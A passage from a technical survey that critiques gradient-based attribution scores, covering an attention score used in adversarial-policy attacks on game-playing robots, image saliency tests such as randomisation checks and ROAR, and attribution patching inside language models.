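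The formula can give a lower score to a moment when the whole output comes from the rival than to one when the rival contributes nothing. In the first case, a = 1 and e = 0, so the difference is 2 and the score is 1/3. In the second, a = 0 and e = 0.5, so the difference is 0.5 and the score is 2/3.

The error comes from using an unscaled gradient as a multiplier, which doubles the rival's feature when it should leave it unchanged. Dividing both gradients by the larger one makes the multiplier for a equal to 1, and the scores become 1 and 2/3, which is the right order. Wu and colleagues call the summed vector "normalized", but the formula they print is a plain sum, so it is unclear from the paper which version produced their results. Their released code would show which one they used. They also normalise the final score to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't correct the error because it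 leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

The table applies both versions to this policy and two variants. The last column gives the largest change in any output when the rival's feature goes to 0 and everything else stays the same.

| Policy and moment | Score as printed | Score with scaled gradients | Effect of removing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + e, with a = 1, e = 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
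| 2a + e, with a = 0, e = 0.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2a + e, with a = 1, e = 0.5 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 2 |
| −2b + e, with b = −1, e = 0 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 2 |
| Outputs 2a + e and −2a + e, with a = 1, e = 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Outputs 2a + e and −2a + e, with a = 0, e = 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Scaling leaves three problems. Between the second and third rows, the rival's contribution rises from nothing to most of the output, but the scaled score stays at 2/3. For this policy the scaled score is 1/(1 + |e|), which doesn't depend on a. It measures how little everything else contributes. A policy that always outputs zero would get a perfect score of 1, although it ignores its rival.

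The fourth row describes the same behaviour as the first, but measures the rival's position in the opposite direction, so that b = −a. Its gradient is negative, so multiplying by it flips the rival to the other side. This choice of coordinates lowers the score from 1 to 1/5.

In the last two rows, the gradients cancel. One output rises with a and the other falls by the same amount, so the summed gradient for a is 0 and the mask removes the rival. A moment when only the rival matters then scores the same as one when only the environment matters. A body with many joints is prone to this, since a single reaction to the blocker may push one joint forwards and another back. If the 17 outputs had equally steep slopes with random signs, the sum would typically be about √17, or 4.1, times one slope, instead of 17 times.

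Summing the absolute values of the derivatives would fix both the cancellation and the dependence on coordinates, but computing the 17 gradients would then take 17 backward passes. The scaling should also use the largest value within the action block. For the policy a + 2e, dividing by the larger gradient of 2 halves the rival's feature. The moment a = 1, e = 0 then scores 2/3, lower than the 5/6 for a = 0, e = 0.1.

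With both repairs, a block with one feature always has a multiplier of 1, so the gradient has no effect on the score. The score is then a perturbation test with everything except the rival set to zero. In a larger block, the gradients only set the relative weights of the rival's features. The simpler calculation in the table's last column orders all six moments correctly with one extra run and no gradient, although it would miss a rival whose move was sufficient but not necessary.

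### How far a stand-in's gradient can be trusted

All the scores in these examples use the policy's own gradient. Wu and colleagues had to use the gradient of F, and the tolerance of 0.05 in F's training is enough to make the two gradients differ greatly. Suppose F matches the policy except for an added 0.05 × sin(100r), where r is one of the rival's features. The error never exceeds the tolerance, so the loss is zero, but the slope with respect to r can be wrong by as much as 5.

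In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that matching a model's outputs perfectly still leaves most gradients undetermined. In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is 0.4 × income for every applicant. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient for gender is still 0.9, but it looks irrelevant beside the new gradients of 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes.

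The general theorem applies to data that lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. For any network, another can give the same outputs everywhere on the surface but have any slopes in the directions leading off it. Robot observations probably lie on such a surface, because physics ties positions, velocities and contact forces together. If realistic observations in You Shall Not Pass had 50 degrees of freedom, perfect imitation would leave the slopes undetermined in the other 330 directions.

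The theorem shows that such networks exist, but it does not show that imitation tends to produce them. Anders and colleagues produced them for image classifiers by training networks specifically to have misleading gradients. The attack itself should also help, because the blocker tries varied movements as it learns. This weakens the correlation between its position and the rest of the observation, and F learns from these new games in every round. The slopes for the rival's features may therefore be better determined than most, though Wu and colleagues did not measure this.

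The masked input is a more serious difficulty. In a sumo game with humanoid robots, the rival's joint positions take up 24 inputs. If the same is true of You Shall Not Pass, the mask sets the other 356 inputs to zero, leaving a runner with no posture, speed or contact with the ground. No recorded game contains such an observation, so F's output there is extrapolation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP that exploits this kind of query. Because both methods test a model on inputs unlike the real data, a model can discriminate on real data and still get explanations that hide it. Nobody designed F to mislead, but its output for an impossible observation may not resemble the runner's.

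*AtomEx* (2026) fits a simple surrogate to the decisions of a vision transformer that classifies images, then deletes groups of features from images to test whether both models' decisions change. Deleting one group changed the transformer's decision in 84 of 1,040 edits for beagles and 79 of 1,216 for school buses. The surrogate's decision changed in only 2 to 4% of those cases. A surrogate like this would badly underestimate how often a single change can alter the real model's decision.

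How a network is trained to copy another affects how closely its explanations match the original's. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) compares explanations of a large network with those of smaller networks trained to copy it. Copies trained with its own method, SubDistill, produced explanations that correlated well with the original's, and much better than those of the other copies. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) tried 12 combinations of network types and found that the copy's architecture limited how much fine spatial detail it could inherit. The Pong stand-in should therefore do well in this respect, since it has the same layer sizes as the policy it copies. In You Shall Not Pass, F has hidden layers of 64 units, while the runner's have 128.

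Even two stand-ins with the same architecture can differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines how random starting weights, data order and dropout (switching off random units during training) affect a network's attributions, and concludes that equally accurate networks are not interchangeable. One check that takes little compute is to train several stand-ins from different random starts and compare their gradients for the action block. If the gradients disagree, the recorded games don't determine them. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all the stand-ins could share the same error.

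### Win rates with different scores

Wu and colleagues tested the attention score by how often the trained blocker won, running each version from eight different starting points. With the weight λ fixed at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08, the blocker won about 50% of games, roughly the same as with Gleave and colleagues' method. It won about 60% with scores from the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and about 40% with feature importances drawn at random.

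The gap between 60% and 40% is the best evidence that the score carries useful information, because both versions let the weight vary from step to step but only one ties it to the policy. The comparison with constant weights is harder to interpret. The constants are small and the scores can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so some of the gain might come from a larger average weight rather than better timing. The random version doesn't rule this out, since random importances also change the size of the weights. Shuffling the real scores among the time steps would have changed their timing but kept their sizes.

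The three gradient methods gave equal results. Wu and colleagues conclude only that the choice of method hardly affects the attack, which is fair. The results do not show that the three methods are equally accurate.

The formula itself could explain similar scores across methods, because the score comes from rerunning F on a masked input, whichever method supplies the gradients. If the implementation scales the gradients, three methods that disagree about individual features can produce nearly the same score for the whole block.

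Training also hides differences between scores. The score only adjusts the weight of one term in the blocker's objective, and the blocker learns from millions of steps. If the runner depends on the blocker mostly in the seconds before they meet, any score that rises in those seconds may train an equally good blocker, even if the score is wrong at every step. The win rate also depends on whether the blocker can exploit the opportunities the score identifies, so an accurate score may not help a clumsy blocker.

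Finally, eight runs are too few to detect small differences. If win rates varied between starting points with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of eight would have a standard error of about 3.5 points and the difference between two such averages a standard error of 5, so a real difference of a few points would go undetected.

The same caution applies to the test of the stand-in. Wu and colleagues replaced the stand-in, F, with the policy's true network and got about the same win rates in both games. In Pong, the attacking agent was already winning about 100% of games with the stand-in, so the true network could not do better. The swap also changed two things at once, because F both supplies the gradients and predicts how the runner would respond to a new move. The result shows that the stand-in was good enough for the attack. Since the researchers had both networks,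 they could have tested the measurement directly by computing the score with each network at every step and reporting how well the two scores matched.

### Hiding the rival

Gleave and colleagues had asked a related question without using gradients. They wanted to know whether their trained blocker beat the runner by changing what the runner observed or by physically getting in the way. The blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

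The experimenters made a masked version of the runner. It had the same network, but its inputs for the blocker's position always showed a typical starting position, whatever the blocker did. This is an intervention because the experimenters set the inputs themselves and watched what happened over whole games.

| Blocker | Runner that sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the runner | wins 14% | wins 99% |
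| Ordinary opponent | wins 53% | wins 22% |

Hiding the adversarial blocker from the runner raised the runner's win rate by 85 percentage points. The blocker's body was still in the same place and following the same policy, so it had been winning through its effect on the runner's observations, not by physical obstruction. Gleave and colleagues also tried blockers that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent alone was not enough to make the runner fall.

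Hiding an ordinary opponent from the runner lowered the runner's win rate by 31 points. Dependence on the rival therefore helped in this case, although it was disastrous in the other. The attention score could not be used to detect this difference because it has no sign and measures the rival's influence on the runner's action, not on the result of the game.

The masking experiment gives one result for a whole game, so it can't show when the runner's dependence on the blocker mattered. The blocker's frozen starting position is also realistic early in a game but false by the time the robots meet, so the masked runner acts on wrong information as well as missing information. Still, masking leaves the data about the runner's own joints unchanged, so the input is far more plausible than one with nearly everything set to zero.

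Someone who has the policy's network could combine the advantages of both approaches, without a stand-in, by hiding the rival at a single step and comparing the actions the policy chooses with and without it. Wu and colleagues needed F because their attacker could watch the runner's observations but not change them. A developer examining its own policy can change them.

### Later work

Later studies of such attacks have kept the stand-in but not the attention score. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) used four games from the same family, including You Shall Not Pass. They trained an imitator alongside the attacker and gave the attacker its predictions of the other robot's actions. They also trained the imitator to play well against the attacker, making it a stronger version of the policy it copies. That may improve the attack, but it would make the imitator's gradients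 a worse guide to the original policy.

*Curiosity in Adversarial Policy* (2022) trains a stand-in network to predict the other agent's value estimate, which is its estimate of its future reward, and uses the activity in one of the network's hidden layers to guide the attacker. A measure of this kind describes the value estimate rather than the agent's choice of action.

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues ran Wu and colleagues' attack as a baseline in games where one hostile agent joins a team. They object that a larger change in an agent's action doesn't necessarily make the action worse for that agent. For example, a runner that swerves away from the blocker has changed its action a great deal but may still reach the line.

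Their replacement uses a network that predicts each teammate's next action. For each teammate, they average these predictions over the moves the attacker might make, then reward the attacker when the average is close to a harmful target action. Their attack did better than its competitors in 10 of 12 simulated tasks and in a test with ten small physical robots. These results show how well the attack works, but the closeness it rewards is not a cleaner measure of how much a policy weights the attacker's move, because a teammate that always took the target action, whatever the attacker did, would get the best possible value.

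Li and colleagues found a problem with measures based on statistical association. They started from mutual information, which is high when one agent's action helps to predict another's. An attacker can raise it by adapting its own moves to what its teammates are about to do, without changing their behaviour. In one simulated task, an attack that included the part of mutual information that reflects this adaptation did worse than Gleave and colleagues' method, which uses no measure of influence.

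Other papers cite the attention score in passing, and their descriptions don't quite match it. The score is one number per time step for the rival's whole action block, and it affects when the blocker tries to disturb the runner, but not which feature the blocker changes. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, describes an attacker that observes which of its actions the opponent attends to most. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on the most sensitive feature of the observation. None of these later papers checks the score against the effect of changing what the policy sees.

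## Testing attribution methods on image classifiers

Wu and colleagues tried three gradient methods because tests on image classifiers had suggested that these methods differ in accuracy. Two 2018 studies did much to establish that view. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether each method's output changed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) deleted the pixels each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy a retrained network lost. Both found large differences between methods, but later studies have traced some of those differences to the tests themselves.

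### Randomising the network

A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture, with one score per pixel. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some popular maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector doesn't use a classifier, yet the outline it draws from a photograph of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird". The researchers designed two tests to find out which attribution methods depend on the network.

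In the weight test, they computed a map for the trained network, randomised the weights of the output layer and computed the map again. They continued down the network until they had randomised all its weights. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network has only memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

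The vanilla gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. It failed the weight test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps, also failed.

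For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the experimenters compared the maps. The outline of the bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Multiplying by the input explains this. If three inputs are 10, 1 and 0, and their gradients are 0.5, −0.8 and 2, gradient times input gives 5, −0.8 and 0. With unrelated gradients of −0.7, 0.6 and −1, it gives −7, 0.6 and 0. The order by absolute size is the same both times because it comes mostly from the inputs. The signs have flipped, but a person looking at the sizes in the picture can easily miss that.

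### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has one digit on an empty background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained network also responds mostly to the digit because there is nothing else in the image. Correct saliency maps for the two networks would therefore look alike.

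They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they removed the bottom half of half the digits, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps from trained and random networks now differed clearly for both the vanilla gradient and Guided Backprop, and on the paired photographs both methods highlighted the one that determined the label. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, but it is enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backprop maps don't depend on what a network has learned.

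*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises how the test measures similarity. SSIM, a common choice, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches in two images. Two maps of independent random noise share no pattern, so they score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that returned pure noise would therefore pass the test easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the test favours them for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

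They also show that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so an accurate map must leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Their theorem implies that if every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in another group of equal size, a unit with random weights gets a larger positive contribution from the weaker group at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely alter the output, in which case an accurate map should barely change either.

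Binder and colleagues' experiment reversed the original ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and recorded how far the classifier's output fell, using three network architectures. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the vanilla gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. A likely reason for the result is that a map outlining the main object does well whenever the classifier relies on that object, even if the map would look the same for another classifier. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

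Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise no longer improves a method's score. As expected, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad then scored worse. But the largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise accounts for only a small part of the differences.

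The other repair computes the entropy of a histogram of each map's scores instead of comparing maps. The entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. A method does well if randomizing all the network's weights raises the entropy. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. This repair avoids the noise problem but ignores where the scores are in the map, since shuffling them among the pixels leaves the histogram unchanged.

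Researchers still use the original test, and its result still depends on how the maps are compared. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from a vision transformer before and after randomisation looked more similar by Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, than by rank correlation. *Playing the Network Backward* also compares the calculations that produce the maps. It represents a backward pass as a distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps looked alike, so similar maps can come from different computations.

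### Deleting pixels and retraining

A deletion test leaves the trained network intact and deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from the input images. A larger drop in accuracy counts as evidence of a better ranking. However, images with missing pixels look unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the images are unfamiliar, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

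Hooker and colleagues trained a network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop came from the images looking unfamiliar to the first network.

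Their benchmark, called ROAR (remove and retrain), makes this retraining part of the test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as a better map.

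Hooker and colleagues illustrated the benefit of retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Accuracy fell quickly as they deleted useless features without retraining the model, so the ranking appeared to be good. When they retrained, accuracy held until they had deleted 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

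The table gives accuracy after deleting 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes).

| Pixels deleted | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random 90% | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Top 90% by edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Top 90% by vanilla gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
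| Top 90% by integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Top 90% by Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| Top 90% by squared SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Top 90% by VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random deletion, and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on two of the datasets, leaving accuracy at 65.0% on Birdsnap and 83.1% on Food 101, almost as high as on undamaged images. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random deletion. Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradient on each noisy copy of the image before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies.

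The plain methods did worse in the table partly because they ranked pixels by signed score. A pixel with a gradient of −5 therefore ranked below one with a gradient of 0.1 and was among the last to be deleted. Squaring the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, brought all three plain methods slightly above random deletion.

Gradients of opposite sign also cancel when SmoothGrad averages them. Gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 on four noisy copies average to 0, while their squares average to 9. The average square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad give similar maps when the average gradient is small. This identity does not explain why both methods beat random deletion by more than 50 percentage points on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues observed that both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods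 removed scattered pixels, and left the reason to later work.

Integrated gradients also ranked low in tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that it did badly in ROAR despite satisfying axioms such as completeness. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or Guided Backprop were removed. GradCAM did much better. The paper suggests that GradCAM's smooth maps may have given it an advantage. With smoothed maps, the paper's own method did about as well as GradCAM.

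### What retraining measures instead

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images by testing a different network, which can learn to use the remaining information. If a picture contains two equally good clues and the original network uses only one, deleting that clue may not reduce the new network's accuracy. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For instance, if a map marks a whole bird, deleting the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

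*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2026) proves that a map can get a better ROAR score by losing all information about the network. In the paper's example, the input is two random bits and the label is a copy of the first. If a network relies on the second bit, an accurate map highlights that bit. Deleting it leaves the first bit intact, so a retrained network gets every case right and the map gets the worst possible score. A map that highlights the first bit for every network contains no information about any of them, but it scores better because deleting that bit reduces the retrained network to guessing.

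Photographs have a similar problem because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Song and colleagues deleted 90% of each image in CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, without using attribution to choose the pixels. The retrained network still reached 61.95% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random. When they instead deleted one random rectangle of the same total area, accuracy was only 5.33%, so the shape of the deleted region alone changed accuracy by more than 56 percentage points.

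They then blurred the maps of existing methods slightly before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant that other researchers had designed to stop the shape of the holes from revealing the label. Many of the improvements were small. But even without added blur, a linear fit on the smoothness of a method's maps explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

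These results weaken but do not quite overturn the strongest finding in Hooker and colleagues' table. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad remove whole objects, so they have the same advantage as a random rectangle. The classifier may also rely on those objects, since a bird classifier presumably does use the bird. The original study's control was scattered random pixels, which are a poor match for a smooth map. Comparing each map with an equally smooth random mask would help separate the two explanations.

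### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies usually report several tests, some of which give attribution methods high scores for properties that have little to do with how the network works.

| Test | What earns a good score | What else can earn one |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | A map that changes with the weights | Noise |
| Deletion without retraining | Top-ranked inputs whose removal changes the output | Removals that make the input look strange |
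| Insertion into a blank input | Top-ranked inputs that restore the output by themselves | Inputs that suffice but are not needed |
| Deletion with retraining | Removal of information about the label | Smooth maps that cut out solid blocks |
| Correlation with removal effects | Scores that add up to predict the effect of removing sets of inputs | A convenient choice of sets or replacement values |
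| Localisation | Scores concentrated on the labelled object | Agreement with a person's outline |
| Stability under noise | Scores that stay the same when the input changes slightly | A map that never changes |

The choice of test matters because the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

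*Playing the Network Backward* tested localisation on a vision transformer. Its adaptation of LRP scored 0.711, higher than every other method it compared, and using ordinary gradients through the attention blocks lowered the score to 0.624. The researchers had chosen the settings by localisation score, which favours the higher figure. Localisation also measures agreement with the object's position, so an accurate map would score badly if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

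*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten tests of faithfulness into one mathematical framework. Four check whether the sum of the scores in a set of inputs tracks the effect of removing that set. The other six check the order of the inputs by removing or inserting them one after another. The paper also trains a network to produce maps that do well on all ten tests, and this network had the best overall result across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. Because the training objective came from the same family of tests, this result shows that a method can learn to satisfy them, but it is weaker evidence that its maps are more accurate in any other sense.

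In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested networks that take sensor readings instead of pixels, so the inputs are more like those of a game-playing policy. The networks predict how many more cycles a simulated jet engine will run from 30 cycles of readings. They compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which sets short stretches of one sensor's readings to zero and records the change in the prediction. They also tested attention weights, which show how strongly a transformer draws on each time step.

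On engines with one operating condition, deleting the 20% of inputs ranked highest by integrated gradients moved the prediction by 35.8 cycles, compared with 35.3 for occlusion. Inserting the top 20% into a blank input left the prediction 11.7 cycles from its original value for integrated gradients and 10.7 for occlusion. Integrated gradients therefore did slightly better on deletion and occlusion slightly better on insertion, but the differences are too small to mean much with 40 engines. Deletion by attention weights moved the prediction by only 12.6 cycles, though this was in a different network.

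In the deletion test on two datasets with six operating conditions, occlusion moved the prediction further than the other method did, by 60.8 cycles against 41.5 on one dataset and 51.6 against 35.1 on the other. Each comparison used one trained network and 20 engines. The two methods can therefore tie on one dataset, while on another, one moves the prediction nearly 50% further. Nguyen and colleagues did not retrain the network or include a random ranking, so some of these effects may arise because the altered inputs were unusual.

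Each of the three methods gave nearly the same ranking after a small amount of noise was added, with correlations of about 0.98. But attention did far worse in the deletion test, so stability under noise doesn't show that a ranking is accurate. Between two networks trained from different random starts, the correlation fell to 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Some of that drop may reflect a real difference, because the two networks may use different sensors.

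### What "more accurate" can mean

In policy A, where either reading is enough for the agent to lift the crate, no list of scores can match the effect of every removal. With a third input, it may be impossible even to rank the removals correctly. Suppose the agent has a weight sensor w as well as its own reading s and its partner's signal p. Removing p alone lowers the probability of lifting by 0.1, because the agent can still use s, and removing w alone lowers it by 0.3. Removing s and p together lowers it by 0.9, because the agent then has neither reading, while removing s and w together lowers it by 0.4. To rank the single removals correctly, w must have a higher score than p, but to rank the joint removals correctly, s + p must exceed s + w, so p must have a higher score than w.

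Guo and colleagues prove that one set of scores can be optimal on all ten of their tests, but they assume that some set of scores best tracks the removal effects for every possible collection of inputs. The crate policy violates that assumption. For such a policy, two methods can each better predict the effects of a different kind of removal, so calling either more accurate has no clear meaning unless the kind of removal is specified.

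A usable definition of accuracy has to specify the network, the output, the inputs that change and the values that replace them. One method is then more accurate than another if its scores better predict what the network does after those changes. Weight randomisation can rule a method out under this definition but cannot show that its predictions are good. ROAR instead measures how much a newly trained network needs the deleted information. Deletion without retraining comes closest to measuring accuracy in this sense, provided the altered inputs are realistic.

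The image studies therefore give no dependable ranking of the three methods that Wu and colleagues used. In ROAR, the vanilla gradient did better than integrated gradients on all three datasets after 90% deletion, and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than both on Birdsnap and Food 101. But all three methods did worse than random deletion, and much of what ROAR measures is the smoothness of the map. The randomisation test cannot rank methods that pass it.

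### From pixels to game features

Some of the problems with images don't arise when the input is a short list of game features. For example, the bias towards smooth maps depends on neighbouring pixels having similar content, and the Pong policy's 13 inputs aren't arranged that way. A weaker form of this bias could appear if a policy receives many consecutive frames, since a rival's position changes little from one frame to the next.

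The small number of inputs also permits a far more thorough test. The rival paddle has four features, so an experimenter can run the policy with each of the 16 possible subsets removed and check a method's scores against every result. The 24 joint positions of a humanoid rival have about 16.8 million subsets, so the experimenter would have to test a sample of them.

Gradients can be compared across pixels because all pixels use the same scale, but a game observation may mix positions, velocities and contact forces. Changing a rival's velocity from metres per second to centimetres per second makes the number 100 times larger and its gradient 100 times smaller, although the policy behaves exactly as before. The gradient's results on images therefore may not hold for such features. Multiplying each gradient by the typical variation of its feature removes the dependence on units. Integrated gradients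 doesn't depend on units either, because it multiplies by the change in the feature, but it still has the weakness that the randomisation tests exposed. The rival's features can get large scores even from a policy with random weights if their values are larger than those of other features.

The effect of strange inputs on image classifiers applies fully to trained policies, and the nearly empty observations in Wu and colleagues' attention score are an example. To keep the input closer to real play, an experimenter can replace the action block with the rival's features from another recorded moment when the ball and the agent's own paddle were in similar positions.

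For policies too, retraining doesn't measure how much the original model depends on an input. If a new Pong policy learns to win without seeing the rival, then information about the rival isn't necessary for winning, but the original policy may still depend on it heavily. In You Shall Not Pass, the original runner collapsed when it faced a fallen blocker. A runner retrained without seeing the blocker might have won nearly every game, and the experiment would not have revealed the dependence that made the original runner lose.

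## Checking gradient estimates against interventions inside language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models can check gradient estimates more directly than the tests on images allow. They use gradients to estimate the effect of one well-defined change, and can then make that change and measure its effect exactly.

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. Most current models are transformers. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process each position separately. Activation patching measures how much one of these components affects an output.

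*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of prompts that ask for a city's country, one naming Barcelona and the other Beijing. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and stores every component's activation (the number or numbers it outputs), then reruns the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing prompt. If the probability of "Spain" drops, that component was carrying information about the city.

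Let a be the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the other. F(a) is a single number computed from the output, such as the log-probability of "Spain", with the prompt held fixed and all later layers recomputed. The exact effect of the patch is:

effect = F(a′) − F(a)

### The estimate and its cost

Attribution patching approximates this effect with a Taylor expansion around the original activation:

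F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a) · ∇F(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + higher-order terms

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the change in activation times the gradient. Apart from its sign, this is gradient times input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline. Doubling the change doubles the term the method keeps but quadruples the second-order term it drops, so the estimate should be worst for large changes.

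One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Activation patching needs the same two forward passes, plus one more for each component or connection patched. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, so patching them all takes 32,493 forward passes for one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten forward passes per second, patching each of them would take more than eight years.

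### Effects that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their exact effects. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an important component with a low estimate may never get checked. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this procedure found the most important components with fewer passes than any alternative they tried, including patching random groups. It also missed some important components, for two main reasons.

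Saturated attention is one cause of error in gradient estimates. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing its key with the current position's query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and one scores 10 points higher. Its weight is 0.99995, and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is about 0.00005. If a patch removes the lead, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.0005. The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

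The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. An estimate that gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 10% gives 0.01, a tenth of the true total. GradDrop, the second remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In at least some of the passes, the effects then no longer cancel. Two of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected were neurons whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as this explanation predicts. A third had no direct effect, so its error must have arisen among the indirect routes.

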